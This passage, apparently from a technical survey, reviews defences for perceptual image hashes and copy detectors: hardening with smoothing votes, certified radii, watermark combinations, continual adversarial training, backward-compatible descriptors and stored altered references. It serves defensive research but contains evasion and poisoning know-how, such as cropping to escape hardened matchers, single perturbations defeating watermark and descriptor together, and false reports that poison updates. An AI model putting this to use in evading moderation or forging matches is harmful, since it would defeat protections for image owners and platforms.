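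Before the owner publishes a picture, the software searches for a small perturbation that makes the picture harder to attack. It rewards perturbations that keep edited, attacked and noisy copies well inside the threshold, and penalises those that visibly damage the picture or make it match unrelated ones. No pixel value may change by more than 16 grey levels. The owner publishes only this hardened version and registers it as the reference, so an attacker has to start from it.

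In one form of randomised smoothing, the matcher compares the query with the reference 100 times, adding fresh random noise to both each time, and returns the majority decision. An attacker may have found a small pocket of images that fail to match, but the majority decision will still be a match if most noisy copies of the attacked image fall outside that pocket.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels. Noise this strong can break matches by itself, so the picture needs hardening first.

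Sun and colleagues attacked 300 images per hash at each of three L2 budgets. The figures below are success rates averaged over the eight hashes.

| Attack | L2 budget | Typical change, grey levels | Undefended | Vote only | Hardening and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 40 | 11.5 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| White-box | 90 | 26 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| White-box | 180 | 52 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
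| White-box, average | – | – | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box, average | – | – | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

The vote alone hardly affected black-box attacks, so hardening accounts for most of the improvement against them. Most of the remaining white-box successes came at the largest budget, which allows changes that visibly ruin a photograph. At the smallest budget, the defence stopped almost every attack.

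The averages include the CertPHash version of PDQ, which can't count as a success because it also matched every unrelated pair. Without it, the vote reduces the average white-box success rate from 99.2% to 50.1%, and both steps together reduce it to 13.5%. Results also vary widely among the other hashes. With both steps, attacks at the middle budget never defeated SSCD but defeated SimDINO, another hash based on a general-purpose image network, for 32.0% of images.

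### Whether the attack was strong enough

Sun and colleagues call their white-box attacker adaptive, but they don't report averaging the attack's gradient over the matcher's noise. An attacker who knows about the vote would want to do this, because the vote depends on the matcher's results on all the noisy images.

The results for SSCD also suggest that the white-box attack could have been stronger. At the largest budget, with both steps in place, it succeeded for 10.0% of images, while the black-box attack succeeded for 17.7%. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything an attacker without it can, so the white-box search must have missed perturbations that work. The black-box attack used coarse patterns, computed on a 64 by 64 grid, which may survive added noise better than fine detail. In the face experiments, coarse perturbations were also more robust to changes to the image.

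A well-designed attack would therefore probably achieve more than 11.8%. The near-zero rate at the smallest budget is encouraging, but the test should be repeated with an attack that accounts for the noise, preferably by another team.

### Deriving the certificate

The vote also makes a proof possible. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match. If an attacker adds δ to the query, the distribution of noisy queries shifts by δ. The vote changes only if this shift lowers the probability of a match to one half.

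The positions of the noisy queries along the direction of δ follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The worst possible matcher accepts every image before some cut-off in that direction and rejects every image beyond it, so the shift moves as many images as possible from accepted to rejected. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other matcher with the same p loses matches faster.

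The cut-off must have a share p of the bell curve before it, which puts it at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, turning a share into a number of standard deviations. After the shift, the probability of a match is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

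R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.23. If p is 0.90, the radius falls to 0.13, and at 0.50 it is zero. The noise in the reference doesn't affect the calculation because the attacker can't change the reference.

The proof holds for any attack method and any network, smooth or not. For a non-match that wins the vote, it would also give a radius within which no forgery can succeed, but Sun and colleagues report radii only for matches.

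### Why almost every hash has the same radius

Nobody knows p exactly. The software runs 5,000 additional noisy comparisons and calculates a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 5,000 give a match, p might be slightly below 1. The lowest value that would still produce N matches in a row with probability α is α^(1/N), so the largest radius the test can report is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

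With α = 0.001 and N = 5,000, the lower limit on p can be at most 0.99862, which gives a maximum radius of 0.2993. After hardening, seven of the eight hashes have an average radius of exactly 0.2993, and NeuralHash has 0.2987. The radii are nearly identical because 5,000 comparisons can't certify a larger one, so they don't show that the hashes are equally robust.

More comparisons raise the limit only slowly.

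| Noisy comparisons, all matching | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.246 |
| 5,000 | 0.299 |
| 100,000 | 0.381 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.435 |

Because of this limit, the radius can't rank the hardened hashes and may understate the benefit of hardening, which raised the average radius from 0.252 to 0.299. The CertPHash version of PDQ also reached the maximum, although it matched every unrelated pair. A matcher that always reports a match would get the largest possible certified radius, so the radius is useful only alongside a low false-match rate.

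The confidence level applies to one pair at a time. If a service certified a million pairs, up to about 1,000 of the certificates could be wrong.

### The certified radius beside the attack budgets

The paper's supplement uses the same scale for the noise, the certified radius and the attack budgets. Each image has 512 by 512 pixels and three colour channels, with values from 0 to 1. The smallest attack budget, an L2 length of 40, is about 134 times the certified radius, and the largest is about 600 times.

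The radius of 0.2993, spread evenly over the image, allows a change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value. In an ordinary 8-bit file, it allows about 5,800 of the 786,432 values to change by one level each. Resaving the picture as a JPEG would usually change far more than that, so the certificate for a published file usually doesn't cover even a recompressed copy. The service could compute a new certificate for the copy, but an attacker who starts from the copy submits only the altered version.

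Stronger noise wouldn't solve this. With 5,000 comparisons, the radius is at most about three times σ, the standard deviation of the noise. A perturbation of 2 grey levels in every value of such an image has an L2 length of about 7. Certifying against it would require a σ of about 2.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable. For images of this size, randomised smoothing therefore can't prove safety against the attacks that defeat undefended descriptors. Only experiments support the good results at budgets of 40 and above.

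CertPHash's guarantee of 8 grey levels is much larger than smoothing's, but it required a small network trained for the purpose, whereas smoothing works with any existing hash.

### What DualShield costs

Hardened SSCD missed 23.6% of ordinary edited copies, compared with 0.5% before hardening. That is an average over seven kinds of edit at their mildest settings, and cropping and rotation account for most of it. Sun and colleagues found that hardened SSCD missed 79.3% of copies when they kept 90% of each side of the picture, and 69.0% when they rotated it by 2 degrees. An evader could therefore usually escape detection by trimming the edges of the picture, without computing anything, which cancels much of the defence's benefit for a copy detector.

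Hardening may cause this because its perturbation depends on exact pixel positions. Cropping and resizing move the pixels, so the cropped copy loses part of the perturbation while the reference keeps it. The vote is also partly responsible, since SSCD missed 35.0% of the cropped copies with the vote alone. Other hashes missed far fewer copies, with DINOHash missing 2.8% of edited copies on average and SimDINO 8.9%.

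Hardening also changed some pictures visibly. SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 for pictures hardened for SSCD. The smallest white-box attack on undefended pictures left an SSIM of about 0.62, so hardening for SSCD does nearly as much damage as that attack. For the CertPHash version of PDQ, SSIM stayed at 0.98 or above. Sun and colleagues note that an owner can choose weaker hardening, but it gives less protection.

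Hardening can't protect a picture that is already in circulation, because an attacker can start from the old copy. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who alters a removed picture and uploads it again. The platform usually didn't publish that picture and so had no chance to harden it, which makes the results for the vote alone more relevant. With only the vote in place, white-box attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time, or 25.5% at the smallest budget.

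The vote also takes time, because each decision needs 100 noisy versions of the query and a certificate needs another 5,000. A registry with millions of entries couldn't run the vote against all of them. It would probably use an ordinary search to make a shortlist, but if the query had been attacked, the matching entry might not be on it. The experiments compared single pairs, so they didn't test the defence in a full lookup.

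The false-match test was also too small for a large registry. For each hash, Sun and colleagues tried 2,000 unrelated pairs made from only 100 images. Even if the pairs were independent, finding no false match would allow a rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 false matches for one query against a million references. They didn't test forgery either. Hardening might make forgery easier because it deliberately makes more images match the reference, even though the search penalises matches with unrelated pictures.

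### Using a watermark as well as a descriptor

A provenance service can look for an invisible watermark and also compare descriptors, accepting an identification from either method. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the two methods together identified 69% of attacked image copies. Combining them helps because they often failed on different copies.

The word "attacked" is misleading here because the researchers describe their watermark tests as routine processing, such as compression, resizing, cropping and filtering, and distinguish this from security against a motivated adversary. They used adversarial perturbations in separate tests of the descriptors. The 69% is therefore best read as how often a record survives ordinary handling, and nearly a third of the copies still end up without one.

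Accepting a match from either the watermark or the descriptor also combines the false alarms of both. The standard detectors for every version of TrustMark detected a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific message the service expects rather than for any watermark. A descriptor lookup could find the candidate record, which would supply the message to check for, but requiring both methods to agree would miss copies that only one can identify.

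Defeating both checks may not be much harder than defeating one. Suppose escaping the descriptor takes an L2 change of 0.3 and erasing the watermark takes 0.4. If the two changes are perpendicular, a single perturbation of length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 does both. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it removes invisible watermarks from the pixels. They also cite experiments in which adversarial perturbations defeated watermark detectors with less visible change than JPEG compression. To measure how much security the combination adds, researchers would have to attack both checks at once under a single perturbation budget.

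## Continual refinement of the matching model

The defences in the previous section do not change after release, but attackers can keep looking for perturbations that the training did not cover. Some researchers therefore propose a repeated cycle in which the operator collects images that evaded the system, trains the model on them, tests it against old and new attacks, and releases the updated model.

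A single round of adversarial training also involves attacking the model many times, but it finishes before release and usually covers one kind of attack. Continual refinement has to cover attacks discovered later. The operator could retrain the model from scratch on every known attack whenever a new one is found, but this takes longer each time. The proposals therefore mostly rely on fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further.

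### Forgetting earlier attacks

A network uses the same parameters against every attack, so fine-tuning on a new attack can overwrite its defence against an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits under the many-step gradient attack, then fine-tuned it on the one-step attack. It then recognised 97.0% of digits under the one-step attack but only 2.6% under the many-step one. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits instead reduced accuracy under the many-step attack to 3.7%. If matchers behave the same way, an operator who updates a hardened model to improve its accuracy on ordinary photographs could remove its protection without noticing.

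The order in which the network learns the attacks matters. When it learned the one-step attack first and the many-step attack second, it still recognised 96.5% of digits under the one-step attack. Zhou and Hua suggest that a model adapting to an easy attack overfits to it. They also found that the network had grouped attacked images of the same object separately for each attack, so learning the new groups disturbed the old ones.

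The simplest remedy is replay, in which the operator keeps old attacked images and mixes them into later training, but privacy rules may forbid keeping them. Zhou and Hua's method, pseudo-replay, uses the previous model as a substitute for the missing images. It takes images from the new attack, adds random noise and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases them. It also blends pairs of attacked images. The new model is trained to match the previous model's outputs on both kinds of altered image while also learning to resist the new attack. Another loss term keeps the new model's outputs similar for an attacked image and its noisy version.

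They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network learned the many-step attack first, then the one-step attack.

| Training | Accuracy under the many-step attack | Accuracy under the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.1% | 60.2% |
| Pseudo-replay | 43.0% | 52.3% |
| Both attacks together | 42.6% | 49.8% |

Pseudo-replay kept the old defence about as well as training on both attacks together, though it scored eight points lower than plain fine-tuning against the new attack. But Zhou and Hua trained and tested on the same two closely related attacks and left out AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks that would probably have lowered all these figures.

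### Learning from a few examples

Zhou and Hua could generate as many attacked images as they needed, but an operator who has just discovered a new kind of evasion may have only a handful. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023, later revised) therefore allows only ten examples per class for each new attack. That is 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes.

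Their method leaves the original classifier alone and adds a second network for attacked images. This network first learns to resist one attack. After that, the part that computes its internal descriptor stays fixed, and only the final layer grows. If there are N classes, an image of class y altered by attack number i gets the label

y + N × i

With ten classes, an image of class 3 altered by attack 2 gets the label 23. The network divides this label by ten and gives the remainder, 3, as its answer. New attacks therefore get new outputs instead of reusing existing ones.

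With only ten examples, the network can memorise them without learning anything general. To reduce this risk, the first round of training includes placeholder classes, which leave room among the descriptors for later attacks. The system also stores the average descriptor for each class under each attack, and trains on these averages alongside the new examples. A small network estimates whether an image has been attacked and weights the two main networks' outputs accordingly. Without it, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped from 95.8% to 55.9%.

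On ImageNet-100, the undefended classifier recognised 89.8% of ordinary images and almost no attacked ones. With the defence, accuracy was 88.1% on ordinary images and between 81.9% and 83.7% under each of nine attacks, applied one after another. All nine limited the change to each pixel value, and most were variants of the same gradient method, so the later attacks differed little from the earlier ones.

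A more varied sequence of attacks on CIFAR-10, including some that change only one or a few pixels, was harder. Average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after eight more attacks. A version with plenty of examples and a separate model for each attack ended at 95.2%, so the limits on examples and memory seem to account for most of the decline.

These figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, because each perturbation targeted only the original classifier. An attacker who knew about the second network and the network that weighs the answers could account for both when computing the perturbation. As with the cleaning steps in the previous section, the results don't show how much protection would remain against such an attacker.

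### Penalising movement of the output

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, change what the model learns in every round, including the one before release. They start from a bound on how differently a model can perform under two attacks. Let h(x) be the classifier's output for image x, a list with one score per class. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move this output, and L₁ and L₂ the average losses under the two attacks. Then, with high probability,

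L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × average of (d₁(x) + d₂(x)) + D

M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the output moves. D accounts for measuring the average on a limited sample of images, and shrinks as the sample grows. The reasoning is that if neither attack can move the output far, both losses stay close to the loss on the unaltered images, and therefore close to each other.

Their regulariser, an extra penalty in the training, is the average over the training images of

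max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

where the maximum is over the altered images x′ that the attack allows. Ordinary adversarial training only asks for the right class under attack. The output can still move most of the way to another class, and a different attack may push it over the boundary. The penalty discourages the movement itself. However, training can measure only the movement caused by known attacks, and the bound also depends on the movement caused by the unknown one, so whether the penalty helps against new attacks has to be tested.

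In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, a classifier learned to resist four attacks, one after another: one made changes with an L2 length of at most 0.5, another shifted pixels slightly, a third changed each value by up to 8 grey levels, and the fourth altered the colours. The table shows the results with the penalty and with replay of earlier attacks. Replay favoured the attacks that caused the most errors. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever of the four attacks works on each image.

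| Attacks learned so far | L2 | Shifted pixels | 8 grey levels | Colours | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Shifted pixels added | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| 8 grey levels added | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Colours added | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Three updates raised the last column by less than four points in total. Most of the benefit came from the penalty in the initial training, since a model trained without it started at 1.2%. With the same updates but no penalty at any stage, the final figure was 29.4%.

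The first update also halved accuracy under the 8-grey-level attack, which the operator in this scenario had not yet discovered. Tests on the two known attacks would not have revealed this drop. An operator should therefore keep some attacks out of training and use them only to test each new version.

The penalty reduced forgetting but wasn't a substitute for replay. When the researchers fine-tuned on only the newest attack each time, the final accuracy against any of the four attacks was 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it.

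The three updates took under ten hours in total, after 17 hours of initial training. Training from scratch on the worst attack for each image took 61 hours and reached 37.4%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, two other image collections, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which approach is better in general.

### From classifiers to matchers

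All three teams tested only classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Dai and colleagues mention face authentication and content moderation as possible uses, but they didn't test a system that compares a similarity score with a threshold. The teams' percentages therefore can't be used to predict how many evasions an updated matcher would stop. Some parts of their methods would be easier to adapt to matching than others.

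Wang and colleagues' method uses labels that have no obvious equivalent in a copy detector, which must handle pictures registered after training. Their second network would also have to produce descriptors that the matcher could compare with the stored references.

The penalty from Dai and colleagues is easier to adapt, because a matcher could apply it to the descriptor. If all descriptors have length 1, the similarity score can't change by more than the query's descriptor moves:

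|f(r) · f(q′) − f(r) · f(q)| ≤ ‖f(q′) − f(q)‖₂

Suppose an attack can move a descriptor by at most 0.1 and the threshold is 0.75. A copy that scores 0.86 is then safe from evasion, and an unrelated picture that scores 0.64 can't become a forgery. Training lowers only the average penalty over the training images, so it doesn't guarantee that limit for a particular upload. The penalty is also zero if every picture has the same descriptor, which is how the DINOHash researchers' first attempt failed. Training would need another term to keep unrelated pictures apart, and each release would need a test of its false-match rate as well as its resistance to forgery.

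### Recomputing the references

A new matching model usually gives every picture a different descriptor, so the operator has to recompute the stored references, a step engineers call backfilling. A classifier doesn't need this step and can start using its new parameters immediately.

At 1,000 images a second, recomputing descriptors for 100 million references takes about 28 hours, and for a billion it takes more than 11 days. *Neighborhood Consensus Contrastive Learning for Backward-Compatible Representation* (2021) describes backfilling as requiring the operator to suspend the system. *FastFill* (2023) describes keeping the old model running to answer queries while the new descriptors are computed in the background. This is less disruptive, but the matcher remains open to the newly discovered attack until the work is finished.

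The new model also needs its own threshold. If the operator replaces references gradually, comparisons with old and new descriptors may need separate thresholds in the meantime.

An operator that has kept only hashes cannot recompute them, because the new model takes a picture as input. Young and colleagues warn that an operator may be unable to migrate a hash database to a new hash, even when the old hash has proved insecure. Shared databases are particularly hard to change, because a company that receives PDQ hashes from another company may never have had the pictures. Whoever holds the originals would have to compute and distribute the new hashes.

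### New descriptors that work with old references

Backward-compatible training tries to avoid this work by making the new model's descriptors comparable with the stored ones. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, formalised the idea and tested it on faces. For two photographs of the same person, the new descriptor of one should be at least as close to the old descriptor of the other as the two old descriptors were to each other. For photographs of different people, it should be at least as far away.

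Face networks often learn by classifying people, with a final layer that names the person from the descriptor. Shen and colleagues kept the old network's final layer unchanged and trained the new network to minimise

loss with the new final layer + λ × loss with the old final layer

If the old layer can identify people from the new descriptors, those descriptors must lie in roughly the same places as the old ones. The number λ sets how much weight this requirement gets.

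They trained their old network on half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photographs, and the new networks on the whole collection. The table shows how many pairs of the same person each combination accepted, with the false-match rate fixed at one in 10,000.

| Model for the query | Model for the reference | Same person accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
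| New, compatible | Old | 80.3% |
| New, compatible | New, compatible | 85.4% |
| New, trained independently | New, trained independently | 87.0% |

Compatible training made the update usable straight away, but gained only 2.4 of the 9.1 points that an independent model gained with full recomputation. Once the references had been recomputed, compatible training lowered the result by 1.6 points. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) similarly reports that compatible models often perform worse than independently trained ones.

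Compatibility can also fail. When the old network had been trained with a different kind of loss, the new one accepted 67.1% of the pairs against old references, less than the 73.3% that the old network accepted on its own. Compatibility may weaken over repeated updates too. In a chain of three versions, the second accepted 56.3% of pairs against references from the first, and the third accepted 54.0%. Both figures are above the first version's own 41.5%, but continual refinement would need much longer chains.

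Some later methods use an adapter, a small function that converts descriptors a model has already computed. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) uses one to make new queries work with an old collection without changing the new model. It notes that an earlier method, which converted the stored descriptors instead, needed extra information about each image from a separate model. A database of bare hashes would not have that information.

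In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) build the descriptor from a classifier's list of outputs instead. Descriptors from two independently trained classifiers can be compared if each position in the list stands for the same class in both. Adding classes changes the geometry, which they correct with a fixed calculation. The old references must already have this form, so the method doesn't work on an existing database of PDQ hashes.

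Compatible training is more promising for such a database, since DINOHash and CertPHash have already learned to reproduce an existing hash. In principle, an operator could hash a query with a hardened network like these and compare the result with the original hashes in the database.

This could make evasion harder, because the attacker controls the query and the hardened network processes it. But if the old hash gives two unrelated pictures the same value, improving the query model can't make their stored hashes different. An exact copy may also score below 1.00. If it scores 0.90 across the two models and the threshold is 0.75, the attacker has to lower the score by 0.15 instead of 0.25. Shen and colleagues tested ordinary photographs, so their results don't show whether compatibility preserves resistance to attack.

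### Attackers between updates

An attacker who has the updated model can compute a new perturbation against it without waiting for the next release. To respond, the operator has to discover the attack, retrain and test the model, recompute the references and set a new threshold.

Dai and colleagues' definition of a successful defence accounts for this delay by allowing a grace period after each new attack, during which the model may perform worse but must still meet a minimum standard. Their penalty helps during this period. With the penalty, the initial model recognised 48.2% of images under the pixel-shifting attack before learning that attack, compared with 2.1% without it.

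Wang and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four unseen attacks rose from 71.9% to 77.0% after four updates on CIFAR-10. With simulated attacks, it reached 88.7% after 30 updates and then stopped improving. Their suggestion that the system might eventually need no further updates seems optimistic, because the four test attacks belonged to the same family as those in training and performance declined over the more varied sequence.

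Keeping each new version secret could also slow attackers down, but this isn't possible if the model runs on users' devices or the operator publishes it.

### Missing and poisoned examples

The training data are a harder problem for matchers. Wang and colleagues assume that web crawlers, security staff and users supply attacked images with correct labels. Because successful evasions of a matcher go unnoticed, the operator mainly collects attacks that failed or that someone reported. Training on these could improve the model mainly against attacks it already handles well.

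Operators can partly solve this by attacking their own model, as Dai and colleagues do in training. This requires knowing how an attack works, but not catching anyone using it. Operators can also learn from published research and from audits with a different matcher. None of these approaches provides examples of an attack that only its inventor knows.

Someone could also submit a false example by reporting an unrelated picture as an altered copy of a registered one. If the operator trains on that pair, the model learns to give the two pictures similar descriptors, which may cause false matches or make a later forgery easier.

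Learning from few examples makes this worse. In the method by Wang and colleagues, each stored average comes from ten descriptors, so one false example moves it a tenth of the way towards that example's descriptor. They also discard submissions that the model already classifies correctly, to avoid unnecessary training. A wrongly labelled picture usually passes this filter because the model's answer differs from the label. If 5 of 100 submissions have false labels and the model already classifies 60 of the genuine ones correctly, filtering leaves 40 submissions, 5 of them false, and the false share rises from 5% to 12.5%.

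Human review should catch crude cases, since a person can see that two pictures are unrelated. The operator can also test each update on a fixed set of unrelated pairs and reject the update if false matches increase. This test may miss an attack aimed at a single reference image, so reviewers should compare every submitted image with the original it supposedly copies.

### Adding altered copies to the database

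Operators can also respond to an evasion by computing the altered picture's descriptor and storing it as another reference. This takes effect at once and requires no training, new threshold or recomputation of existing references. Because the model doesn't change, it can't lose its ability to match earlier alterations. This approach works well when people keep sharing the same altered file, with or without light compression.

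It works much less well when each person alters the picture differently. Suppose two altered copies each score just under 0.75 against the original. If the attacks moved the descriptor in unrelated directions, the similarity between the two copies is about

0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

The two altered copies are therefore less similar to each other than to the original, and storing one doesn't help to find the other. A small DINOv2 descriptor has 384 numbers, so there are 383 perpendicular directions in which a copy's descriptor could move away from the original's. Pixel changes may not reach all of these directions equally easily, and an attack without randomness may produce the same perturbation every time. But Jain and colleagues found that repeated attacks on one picture gave widely different hashes, which suggests that attackers have many directions to choose from.

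Extra references also produce more false matches, about ten times as many if an operator stores nine altered copies of every original. Updating the model can reduce the effect of many similar perturbations without adding any references. An operator could store altered copies immediately and also use them in the next update, but would have to keep the pictures themselves so that their descriptors could be recomputed with the new model.

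Some face matchers add references automatically. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026) describes a system that stores a new descriptor after a successful match if its similarity to those already on file is at least the matching threshold but no higher than 0.985. The system treats anything above that as a duplicate. Adding references helps it recognise people from new angles without retraining. It could also make a single successful impersonation permanent, because the forged photograph's descriptor would become a reference for the victim. Later attempts would only have to resemble the forgery.
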